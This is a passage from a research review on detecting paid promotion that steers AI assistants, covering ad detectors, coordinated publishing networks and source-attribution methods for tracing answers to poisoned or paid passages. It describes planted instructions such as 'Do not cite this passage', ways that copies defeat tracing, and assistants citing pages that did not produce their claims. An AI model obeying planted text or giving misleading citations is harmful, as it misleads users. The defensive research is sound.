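In the third row, a provider that demoted every flagged page would demote about 13 honest pages for each manipulated one. Even at 20%, more than half of the demoted pages would be honest. The same detector is much more reliable if the provider uses it only where manipulation is common, such as on questions about which product to buy. Honest sellers in that market would then face nearly all of the false alarms, so it is important that they can appeal.

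A detector can also miss a lot of manipulation even when most of its flags are correct. On web pages, SCI-Defense wrongly flagged only 0.4% of honest texts. If 2% of web pages carried arguments like CORE's, about 72% of its flags would be correct, but it would still miss half of the manipulated pages.

Some of the judge's individual decisions are close to arbitrary. When Yu and colleagues reworded its instructions, its overall accuracy held up fairly well, but only 72% of the 180 texts got the same decision in all five scorings. A flag from a score near the threshold might justify a second look at a page, but it is weak grounds for removing it.

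### Promotion inside the finished answer

A detector can also scan the assistant's answer. This doesn't need the provider's help, so a browser extension could do it, much as an ad blocker works on web pages. It would be useful because people struggle to identify advertisements in generated answers, as Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025) note in *Overview of Touché 2025*.

In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected 11,303 answers to mostly commercial queries from YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, then had GPT-4 insert an advertisement into copies of about 6,000 of them. They trained two small classifiers on the resulting dataset. The better one found at least 93% of the advertisements in every product category, and usually more than 90% of its flags were correct. Part of this success came from repeated wording in the advertisements,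 399 of which GPT-4 introduced with "for those who". GPT-4, with instructions but no training for the task, found 77% of the advertisements, but only 48% of its flags were correct.

Many of GPT-4's apparent false alarms were arguably correct. Three annotators re-examined 50 answers that GPT-4 had flagged even though they contained no inserted advertisement, and a majority agreed with GPT-4 on 26. Some of the original answers had picked up a company's own promotional language from the search results. Such promotion reaches even an ad-free assistant, but the dataset labels those answers as clean, so a classifier trained on it learns to let them pass. Schmidt and colleagues recommended studying advertisements that come from the search results, which their own detectors were not built to find.

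Later work has mostly continued to study inserted advertisements. Touché, an annual series of research competitions, added the subject in 2025, with one task for hiding advertisements in answers and another for detecting them. Four teams took part. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes how one team developed its advertisement writer and its detector against each other, which is closer to the contest between a real advertiser and an ad blocker.

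Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how well detectors work when advertisers change their style. They trained detectors on an existing collection, then had newer models write new advertisements for the same products, openly or covertly, with emotional or factual appeals. Covert advertisements with factual appeals were usually the hardest to detect. The table shows the share of advertisements that three of the detectors caught.

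| Detector | Advertisements like those in training | Covert, factual advertisements by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token in context | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, comparing neighbouring sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, checking which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

ModernBERT also raised very few false alarms, and it is small for a language model. It was much less precise about where an advertisement begins and ends, marking the exact boundaries of 82% of the items, advertisers and other promotional phrases in the older advertisements and 69% in the covert factual ones. An ad blocker needs those boundaries to remove the promotion without damaging the rest of the answer.

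These results don't carry over to commercial steering. A model added each advertisement after another system had finished the answer, so the detector can look for a passage that doesn't quite fit. If a paid article leads an assistant to prefer Tarnfell's boots, the assistant writes the whole answer, and there may be no such passage. Heineking and colleagues plan to study advertising that influences the answer as the model writes it, but their published results don't cover it.

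The same difficulty affects removal. In Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, teams classify an answer, mark the advertisement and rewrite the answer without it. In the organisers' example, a list of coffee makers ends with a plug for a cold-brew tea bottle, and deleting the plug restores the original answer. But if paid pages have moved Tarnfell from third place to first, deleting the sentence about Tarnfell removes a boot that may have deserved third place. At Touché's September 2026 meeting, a ZHAW team presented a detector that uses the user's query and neutral reference text. A reference could also help detect steering, since a steered answer may look odd only when compared with an unsteered one, but somebody would have to produce a reference that the same paid pages hadn't influenced.

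### Persuasion is not payment

Suppose two bloggers publish the same review of a Tarnfell boot, word for word, but Tarnfell paid only one of them. Any detector that reads only the text, however good, must give both reviews the same score.

The errors would go in both directions. SCI-Defense would probably flag a review by an unpaid customer who describes three rival pairs that fell apart and urges everyone to buy Tarnfell boots. It would probably pass a paid magazine article that lists accurate specifications in a measured tone, although only the article counts as commercial steering. A provider could reasonably discount hard selling whether or not anyone paid for it, but it should then describe the filter as a rule about style, not as a way to find sponsored content.

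Evidence of payment has to come from outside the passage, for example from who published it and what else they publish. The accounts that posted about the invented PedoSAT technique for $14 had earlier posted about unrelated lines of business. A detector that reads one post at a time would miss those earlier posts.

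## Detecting coordinated publishing across accounts

The 13 posts about PedoSAT are easier to notice as a group because the vendor published them all within half an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that abruptly change topic, near-duplicate posts on several platforms, posts published close together, and new pages that AI tools cite unusually quickly. They did not test how well these signals work, and they warn against using them to label any single page as paid.

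The aim is to find coordinated clusters, which are sets of accounts or pages that look independent but publish for the same client from one operation. Researchers who study fake reviews began working on much the same problem long before AI assistants existed.

### Patterns that appear only in groups

*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon reviewers who seemed genuine individually. None of their nine reviews copied another, and five had only "helpful" votes. But all three reviewers had given five stars to the same three products within four days, and none had reviewed anything else.

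People paid to write fake reviews write a lot of them, so the same names often appear together on different products. Mukherjee and colleagues searched for sets of reviewers who had at least three products in common and found 7,052 candidate groups. Many were innocent, since plenty of people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad. Eight employees of online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups and agreed closely, although individual fake reviews are hard to recognise. However, the researchers had given them a list of warning signs, including reviews posted close together, so the judges' labels are weak evidence that those signs identify fake reviews.

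*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* presents a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. They link accounts that share a trace, such as an image, a phrase or a posting time, and then look for tightly connected groups. Common traces count for less, because thousands of accounts can mention the same celebrity without coordinating.

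Suppose three bloggers each review a Tarnfell boot once a year, on days they choose independently. The chance that all three pick the same day is 1 in 365², or about 1 in 133,000. But a platform that checked a million trios would find seven or eight matches by chance. And if Tarnfell had launched the boot that morning, three honest bloggers could easily post on the same day. An innocent explanation is much less plausible when the same bloggers' reviews coincide for several unrelated brands.

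Paid posting leaves such patterns partly because of how companies organise the work. *Battling the Internet Water Army* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2011) is a study of paid commenters in China for which one of the researchers took a job as a poster. Posters chose assignments from a list, normally had three hours to finish and earned money for each post that passed a check. On large jobs, one team planned the schedule and another supplied accounts and templates. The rules forbade copying other people's comments, but payment by the post gave workers a reason to copy anyway.

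### Purchases as ground truth

Chen and colleagues could not confirm who else had been paid. They read the comments of 552 users and marked 70 as "potential" paid posters, so any detector trained on those labels learns to reproduce their judgment. Researchers can confirm at least a few paid accounts by buying the service themselves. *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media* (2013) mentions researchers who bought samples of spam accounts from online merchants, and *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites a study in which researchers identified reposting bots by buying them on a black market.

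For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds for five-star reviews, and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. They compared these with 2,714 competing products. The table shows how well a model separated the two groups. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model used | Separation |
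|---|---|
| Reviewers shared with other products | 0.89 |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.87 |
| Words in the reviews | 0.86 |
| All of these, plus images | 0.93 |

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than the wording of the reviews, so the better reason to use them is that they are harder to disguise. A reviewer can easily change the wording, but a seller who wants to avoid shared reviewers has to find people who don't also work for other sellers. However, if Amazon banned every product the method caught, a seller could get a rival's product banned by buying fake reviews for it, as He and colleagues point out.

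### How GEOHunter mapped a network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a purchase and ended up with a map of thousands of accounts. For *GEOHUNTER*, they ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts written articles, and on 360kuai, a news platform of the search company Qihoo 360. The two accounts that published them were the only ones the researchers knew to carry paid placements. They found the rest by following client names:

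1. They collected an account's article titles and had a language model pick out the names of likely clients.
2. They kept a name only if it referred to one specific business or product, appeared word for word in the titles, was what the article promoted and was rare in ordinary writing. This excluded famous brands.
3. They searched the platforms for each name and listed every account that had used it in a title.
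4. They accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signals. It wrote about two or more clients, it shared an identical or very similar title about a client with another account, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
5. They went back to the first step with the accounts they had accepted.

The search also covered Baijiahao, the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu. The researchers stopped searching each platform when new network accounts averaged less than 15% of the results over five searches. In total, they accepted 3,755 accounts. They analysed the articles of 1,985 accounts, leaving out genuine news outlets that carry sponsored content, and counted 466,357 paid placements.

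Nearly all the promotion for little-known clients was for ordinary goods and services, such as cat food, dehumidifiers and exam preparation, though health products made up 17% and financial services 14%. One bicycle brand appeared in the titles of 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. The articles had 716 different titles, so a filter for exact copies would have missed many of them.

On Bilibili, the median network account had 9 followers, compared with 913 for genuine news outlets. One account with a news-style name had 3 followers and had placed 915 articles for 44 clients. Most of Bilibili's network accounts seem to have been created to publish placements, as 68% of those outside the car industry published one as their first article. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account had thousands of followers, so a small audience is not a reliable sign on every platform.

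### How accurate the map is

One annotator read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts, without seeing the three signals, and reached a definite judgment on 72 accounts. The table compares those judgments with the rule's results.

| | Annotator: network | Annotator: independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted | 60 | 5 |
| Rule rejected | 5 | 2 |

The rule accepted 65 accounts, of which 60 belonged to the network, so its precision was 92.3%. The network had 65 accounts in total, so recall was also 92.3%. The sample contained only seven independent accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. Accepting all 72 accounts would have given nearly the same precision, 90.3%, and a recall of 100%.

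That is a false-positive rate of 71%, though with only seven accounts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%. The rule is lenient because one signal is enough, so a hobbyist who reviews two little-known bicycle brands could qualify. Suppose a platform applied the rule to 1,000 accounts that had written about such brands, 100 of which belonged to a network. It would flag about 92 of the 100, but also about 640 independent accounts. Even at a false-positive rate of 36%, most flagged accounts would be independent. The rule is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for removing them automatically.

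The count of placements is also an estimate, because only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title. For the others, the researchers inferred promotion from the form of the title, a trained classifier or the account's history. An annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 Bilibili articles, but the agreement is only moderate after allowing for chance.

Tang and colleagues regard their totals as lower bounds because the search could reach only accounts that used a known client name in a title. They used how often the same accounts turned up in different searches to estimate that they found 66% of the reachable accounts on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. But these estimates assume the rule's decisions are correct. Wrongly accepted accounts inflate the count, so the network could be larger or smaller than reported.

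### Comparing synchronized posting with chance

Two accounts that each write about a brand most weeks will often do so in the same week, even if their owners aren't coordinating. For each client, Tang and colleagues measured the share of an account's active weeks in which another account also posted about that client. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, they then shifted each account's posts by a random number of weeks, wrapping any that ran past the end of the calendar back to the beginning.

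If an account posts about Tarnfell in weeks 2, 3 and 7 of a ten-week period, shifting those posts by four weeks moves them to weeks 6, 7 and 1. The account still posts as often and with the same gaps, but any alignment with other accounts is now accidental. Repeating this with different shifts shows how much overlap independent accounts would produce.

| Platform | Actual overlap (median client) | Overlap expected by chance | Clients above chance | Still above chance after correcting for many tests |
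|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 61.5% | 29.4% | 98 of 175 | 84 |
| Baijiahao | 43.8% | 18.0% | 32 of 106 | 16 |
| 360kuai | 50.0% | 29.4% | 30 of 124 | 0 |

Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about 9 of Bilibili's 175 clients would have exceeded chance without any coordination. The evidence is strong on Bilibili but weak for any individual client on 360kuai. The results could also be circular, because accounts could qualify for the network by posting on the same day as other accounts. When the researchers left out the Bilibili accounts that had qualified only that way, 101 of 174 clients still exceeded chance.

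The random shifts can't rule out a shared cause. A product launch or seasonal sale could lead honest writers to post in the same weeks, and the test would flag that overlap too. Copying between platforms is harder to explain by a shared cause. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and the median copy appeared 32 minutes after its original. One of the two accounts they started from closely matched a similarly named account on Baijiahao. Sixteen of the Baijiahao account's 17 articles had the same title as an article from the first account, and the matching articles were usually published within about a minute of each other.

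### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants nine questions of the kind that the network's articles claim to answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They usually put each question to each assistant three times. Five of the assistants were Chinese services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. The others were ChatGPT, Gemini and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers retrieved 1,580 of the pages that the assistants cited and attributed pages to the network at three levels of strictness, each including the one before.

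| Level | What it counts | Share of cited pages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages by a network account | 4.5% | Misses copies on other websites |
| Extended | Also pages with a matching title about the same client, or a network account in the byline | 7.2% | Includes some genuine news reports |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% | Includes honest coverage of the client |

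The first two shares fall to 3.9% and 5.8% without the genuine news outlets and false matches that the researchers found. The 20% figure does not measure the share of pages that someone paid for, since an independent review of the bicycle brand would also count.

The paper concludes that all nine assistants cite the network's articles, but for ChatGPT the only evidence is the 16% of its cited pages that counted at the broad level, and these could all be honest coverage. None counted at the other two levels. The ChatGPT tests also used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, models from 2024, through another company's search service. The study didn't test Claude.

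Wenxin relied on the network most, with the network accounting for 18% of its cited pages at the strict level. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which, like Wenxin, is owned by Baidu. Common ownership alone doesn't explain this, because Qihoo's assistant cited nothing from Qihoo's 360kuai. The assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had written about the clients, but only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili.

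A second set of questions tested whether answers named the clients. It covered 14 little-known clients with long campaigns, each paired with a leading brand in the same category from outside the network. Across 334 answers from eight assistants, the client appeared in 52% and the category leader in 68%. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, but at most 17% of the time in four others, including cat food.

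These rates don't measure commercial steering, because nobody knows how often assistants would have named the same clients without the paid articles. In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the rest, but a client with a good reputation would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers.

Among the 14 clients, those that published more were no more likely to be named. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and all 14 published heavily, but a separate test of 40 clients with a wider range of volumes also found no relationship. These results don't show that the articles had no effect, since a few articles may be enough, or struggling brands may buy more of them. But they give clients reason to doubt a vendor who promises that more articles will bring more recommendations.

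The assistants repeated some of the network's claims but also gave information that undercut them. When asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although some answers also cited network articles defending the company. Articles promoting the bicycle brand had called it "king" of a traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers. Wenxin repeated this in two of three answers, while Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

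### How the network adapted

Ranked lists featured prominently in the Chinese television exposé of March 2026, and the network later used fewer of them. On Bilibili, the share of placements with ranked-list titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles based on a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. A detector trained to recognise "top ten" articles would have become less useful within months.

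The change was uneven. Among 135 accounts with at least 20 placements both before and after the broadcast, 60% published a smaller share of rankings afterward, but the median account's share changed little. The bicycle campaign kept publishing mostly rankings until the end of August. In early September, 71 of its 80 new articles were in other formats, including supposed corrections that called rankings misleading and then claimed to give the brand's real standing. Many of these came from accounts that had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

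The switch coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator, but titles alone can't show whether the vendor was avoiding detection or the client had asked for something new. The number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues conclude that coordination is a more durable signal than wording, and they recommend that assistants stop counting a cluster's pages as independent sources. The conclusion is plausible, but the synchrony figures pool posts from before and after the broadcast, so they don't show whether the accounts' posting stayed as synchronized afterward.

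Vendors could also disguise the coordination by giving each client its own accounts, spreading posts over several weeks and having a language model write every title afresh. This would cost more, since they would need more accounts, and they could no longer fill the web with copies in minutes. But accounts with nine followers are probably much cheaper to replace than the Amazon reviewers in He and colleagues' study, each of whom had to buy a product and wait for a refund. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, and that not all coordination is manipulation.

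### Evidence from platforms outside China

In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on X that posted mainly in Chinese but had posts that X classified as Japanese. This is the largest comparable map of commercial coordination outside China's own platforms, though it has no connection to AI assistants. The researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and other superficial differences, then looked for wording that more than three accounts had posted and at least one had repeated more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts consisted of such wording.

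The most common message appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the clean-up. Offers of easy money and similar solicitations made up 23% of the accounts' output, and political claims made up 0.04%. Half of the accounts were active for less than two days.

X had suspended 97% of these accounts by the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This difference supports their method but doesn't prove it's accurate, because X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions. The method would miss most of the network in *GEOHUNTER*, whose articles vary much more. Only 7.5% of the placements that Tang and colleagues compared had exactly the same title as an article on another account.

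Evidence that companies use Reddit posts to promote products through AI assistants comes mainly from moderators and Reddit itself. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a biohacking forum accuse peptide and hormone companies of covertly posting there to reach AI chatbots. Some campaigns use accounts with long, ordinary-looking histories or pay real people to post, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. A detection rule that looks for new accounts would miss both tactics.

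Reddit says its systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. The company uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and checks new accounts before they can post. The daily figure doesn't measure how much covert promotion Reddit missed or how many honest posts it removed.

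### Signals that only platforms can see

A platform can check directly whether accounts share an operator, while outsiders have to infer it from public posts. The platform has the internet addresses people log in from, and usually the phone numbers or email addresses they registered with. If the 188 accounts that promoted the bicycle brand all logged in from one office, the platform could see this even if the vendor had carefully varied the titles. Mukherjee and colleagues expected internet addresses to make their method more accurate, but only the companies had that data.

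No single platform sees the whole campaign, however. Of the little-known clients in *GEOHUNTER*, 82% appeared on at least two of the three platforms, which belong to different companies. An assistant's provider separately sees which new pages its searches return, how soon after publication, and for how many users. Combining these records would make clusters easier to find but also mean sharing private information about people who have done nothing wrong.

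A platform may also have little reason to look for coordinated publishing. In 2011, Chen and colleagues found that public relations firms employed staff to maintain good relations with website administrators, so the administrators would leave paid posts up. The researchers thought bonuses might even lead some administrators to highlight the posts. A platform that earns money from traffic or paid articles could still lose revenue by removing such content.

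Even complete login records may not reveal who paid, because the client usually pays the vendor outside the platform. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that fake reviewers often organise through private channels outside the platform too. Finding the client's name in hundreds of articles also doesn't show what the client agreed to. Tang and colleagues point out that a brand may have bought distribution from an agency without knowing how the agency would carry it out.

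## Tracing an answer to its sources and to whoever paid

Suppose an assistant tells a user that Tarnfell makes the most reliable boot for wet ground, and someone suspects that Tarnfell paid for the praise. Proving this means linking the statement to the passage that caused it, the passage to its author, and the author to Tarnfell's money. Each link needs its own evidence, because an unpaid review can cause a recommendation, and a paid article can be among an assistant's sources without affecting the answer. If each link is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%.

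### Citations as evidence of a cause

Most assistants that search the web attach citations to their answers. The cited page may not support the statement, though readers take the citation as a record of where it came from. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims from thousands of Google's AI-written search summaries with the cited pages and found that 11.0% lacked support. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, and they contradicted most of the other unsupported claims.

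*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a much worse result for medical questions, where the cited text supported only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that an automated judge could score. The difference in subject explains some of the gap, since more than half of the summaries Xu and colleagues studied were about sport or entertainment. They also used a lenient test, counting a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the summary backed it.

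A cited page can support a statement without having played any part in producing it, because a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a page that agrees. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained to give correct answers with the models they started from. The training made no measurable difference to how often the agents attached citations this way. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded correct answers without checking whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

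Pages can also influence an answer without appearing in its citations. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, ChatGPT's developer interface returned 37 pages per question on average and cited about three. A paid article among the uncited pages could affect the recommendation without the user ever seeing the article.

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.3% of the sources listed by DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao were never cited in the body of the answer. Across four Chinese assistants, about 13% of brand mentions matched none of the cited pages. Those brands could have come from the models' weights or from pages that the assistants read but didn't list.

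Similar answers can also cite very different sources. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, compared Baidu's Chinese summaries with Google's English ones. The two sets shared only 25 of 3,095 websites, though answers to the same question were usually fairly close in meaning. The website counts cover all questions together, so they can't show what happened in any one answer. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could often have given much the same answer without a particular page, and a list of citations doesn't show when that is true.

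### Removing sources to find the cause

Context attribution measures which parts of what the model read caused a given statement. The simplest method removes one source at a time and checks how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement:

score of a page = ln P(statement | all pages) − ln P(statement | all pages except this one)

The model only computes the probability of words it has already written, so it doesn't have to write any new answers. As *AttriBoT* (2024) explains, this takes one run of the model per source plus one for the full set, so 37 pages need 38 runs. The result is narrower than the steering figure used so far because it concerns one exact sentence, while an assistant could recommend Tarnfell in many different words.

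Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once:

1. They split the text that the model read into sources, usually single sentences.
2. They delete each source with a probability of one half and compute how likely the model is to write the same statement from what remains.
3. They repeat this with different random deletions, 32 times in the basic version.
4. They fit a simple linear model that predicts the statement's probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sources were present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.
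5. They use each source's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Attribution then takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the text, it received the highest score more than 95% of the time. But an instruction that overrides everything else is easy to trace, and ordinary sales claims spread over several pages are probably harder.

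The method can also miss a source that influences a statement through an earlier sentence. If an answer states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, so deleting sources may hardly affect it. Recommendations often have this form. An assistant might write that Tarnfell's boots are the most waterproof and conclude that the user should buy them. A tester who examines only the conclusion could find no source for it, so the tester also needs to examine the reasons before it.

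Removing sources is also a poor way to distinguish a page's influence from the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), where guessing scores 0.5, removing one source at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage weakens the support for every possible answer at once, so the model never has to choose between them. It might work better to edit the passage, for example by replacing "Tarnfell" in the paid article with an invented brand and checking whether the recommendation changes to match.

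### Two copies of the same page

In the earlier example, two paid pages that made similar claims together raised Tarnfell's chance of being recommended from 41% to 62%. Now suppose the pages are exact copies, so either one alone has the same effect as both.

| Paid pages the model reads | Chance of naming Tarnfell |
|---|---|
| Neither copy | 41% |
| Copy A only | 62% |
| Copy B only | 62% |
| Both copies | 62% |

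Removing copy A or copy B alone doesn't change the answer, because the other copy is still there. An auditor who relied on single removal would therefore give both pages a score of zero and clear them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoids this. It adds the pages one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. Copy A adds 21 points if it comes before copy B and nothing if it comes after:

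credit for copy A = ½ × (62 − 41) + ½ × (62 − 62) = 10.5 points

Copy B gets the same, so each receives half of the 21 points. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of combinations doubles with every added page. Eight pages have 256 combinations and 50 have more than 10¹⁵, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of random page orders.

ContextCite's random deletions would also give each of two copies about half the credit if the linear model predicted plain probabilities. But the scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows, because a copy matters only when all the others have been deleted. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 2.1 points, but its weight in the linear model would be 21 ÷ 2⁹, or about 0.04. Only one random deletion in 1,024 removes all ten copies, so a set of 32 deletions would miss the effect entirely about 97% of the time.

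Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to have trouble when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions against a few extra deletions. With ten copies, those deletions would almost certainly leave at least one in place, so the check would pass. A client can therefore make paid influence harder to trace by buying more copies, and these can be cheap, since the $14 order for PedoSAT bought 13 posts.

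Copies can even make paid influence look like something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes a statement to the model's own knowledge if removing the sources one at a time never makes the statement less likely. Applied to Tarnfell's two copies, the rule would wrongly attribute the statement to the training data.

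Grouping the copies before measuring anything solves this. Removing both together lowers the chance from 62% to 41%, the full 21-point effect.

Shapley values can't replace grouping pages by who is behind them, because they assign credit to paid pages even when the payment made no difference. Suppose an unpaid reviewer has independently published the same praise as the two paid copies, and that review alone would also bring the chance to 62%. Each of the three pages then gets 7 points, so the paid copies get 14 between them. But removing both paid copies leaves the chance at 62%, so the steering is zero. To measure this correctly, a tester has to keep the unpaid review out of the paid group, even though it makes the same claims.

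Tang and colleagues found a real case of this problem, in which the claim that the bicycle brand was "king" appeared on both a network account's page and the website PCauto. The two pages shared a passage of 2,630 characters. Of the two Wenxin answers that repeated the claim, one cited both pages and the other cited only PCauto, so blocking the network account might not have changed either answer. The evidence also doesn't show which page supplied the claim or which was copied from the other.

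### Tracing planted passages

Security researchers have developed faster ways to trace a wrong answer to text that an attacker planted. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the passages a model read into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits them in half, repeating this until only single passages remain. In one test, a small open model read 50 passages per question from a database containing five planted ones, each of which could usually produce the wrong answer alone. Every tracing method had to select five passages as the likely sources of the wrong answer.

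| Method | Suspects that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which passages it used | 74% | 0.9 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 24% | 32.5 |
| Show the model one passage at a time | 87% | 1.8 |
| Shapley values from ten random orders | 82% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 deletions | 83% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |

Single removal did badly for the same reason as in the Tarnfell example. ContextCite did better because there were only five planted passages and it used far more deletions than usual. All five passages would disappear together in one deletion out of 32, or about 16 times in 500.

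Showing the model one passage at a time was nearly as accurate as TracLLM and 80 times faster, but it often misses passages that work only in combination. For example, one page might argue that grip matters most in a wet-weather boot, and another that Tarnfell's grip is the best. In a test with pairs of planted passages that depended on each other, this method found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%.

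Asking the model takes the fewest resources, but the planted text can interfere with this method. In another test, with GPT-4o, malicious instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" lowered the share of correct suspects from 74% to 56%.

A method that always flags five passages will flag innocent ones whenever fewer than five were planted. When Wang and colleagues planted only one passage, TracLLM flagged it 92% of the time, but only 18% of the passages it flagged were planted. Penalising all five publishers would usually punish four honest ones along with the attacker.

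*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces an answer using the model's attention weights, internal numbers that reflect how strongly each word the model has read affects the word it is writing. On one dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace flagged were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. Copies also make tracing harder for this method, because the model's attention spreads across all the passages that could produce the answer. AttnTrace reduces the problem by scoring random subsets of the passages, in which the copies are less likely to appear together.

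When a poisoned passage has many copies, removing the ones the model read may just bring up others from further down the search results. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore repeats the search, identifying the passages responsible for the wrong answer each time, until none remain in the top results. A similar search could help find all the articles when a vendor has published dozens of near-identical ones.

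All of these methods start from an answer that someone already knows is wrong. But a recommendation of Tarnfell may be sound, and tracing it will turn up honest reviews as readily as paid ones.

Tracing also requires the text the model read, which usually only the provider has. Asking the question again is not a reliable substitute, because *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found in an audit of AI search on Reddit that identical queries often retrieve quite different sources. Outsiders also have to substitute an open model for a closed one, and the open model may rely on different pages. To make its answers traceable, a provider would need to save the retrieved evidence with each answer.

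### From a page to its author

A byline is only the publisher's claim about who wrote a page. On Baijiahao, 11.5% of the accounts in the network that Tang and colleagues mapped had names resembling those of news outlets, compared with 5.0% of the accounts their rule rejected. Matching bylines by computer adds errors. Of 33 cited pages that the researchers linked to the network by byline, 13 were genuine news reports and four matched only because a name appeared inside a longer string of text.

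The style of a text reveals even less about its author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector on sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and it classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Many honest writers use AI, and the detector can't identify who published the text or who, if anyone, paid for it.

Digital signatures provide stronger evidence. The publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed the file and that not a word has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard attaches a signed record to a file, which can include who made it, the tools they used and any later edits. So far, publishers have used it mainly for images and video.

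If an outdoor magazine signed its article about Tarnfell, readers could be sure the magazine stood behind the text, but they would learn about the fee only if the magazine included it in the record. A signature with a trusted timestamp could also show that one copy of an article existed by a certain date, which might help establish who copied whom. But a copier can remove the signature and republish the text. Most web pages have no signature, so a missing one is not a sign of dishonesty.

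### From an author to a payer

Some kinds of evidence can prove that money changed hands, but each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate code in a link | The publisher can earn a commission on sales | Whether the brand ordered the article |
| Disclosure on the page | The publisher admits a commercial tie | Whether other pages have ties they don't disclose |
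| Test purchase | The seller published this article for money | Who paid for the seller's other articles |
| Invoices and messages from a lawsuit | Who paid whom, and for what | Anything the parties didn't record |

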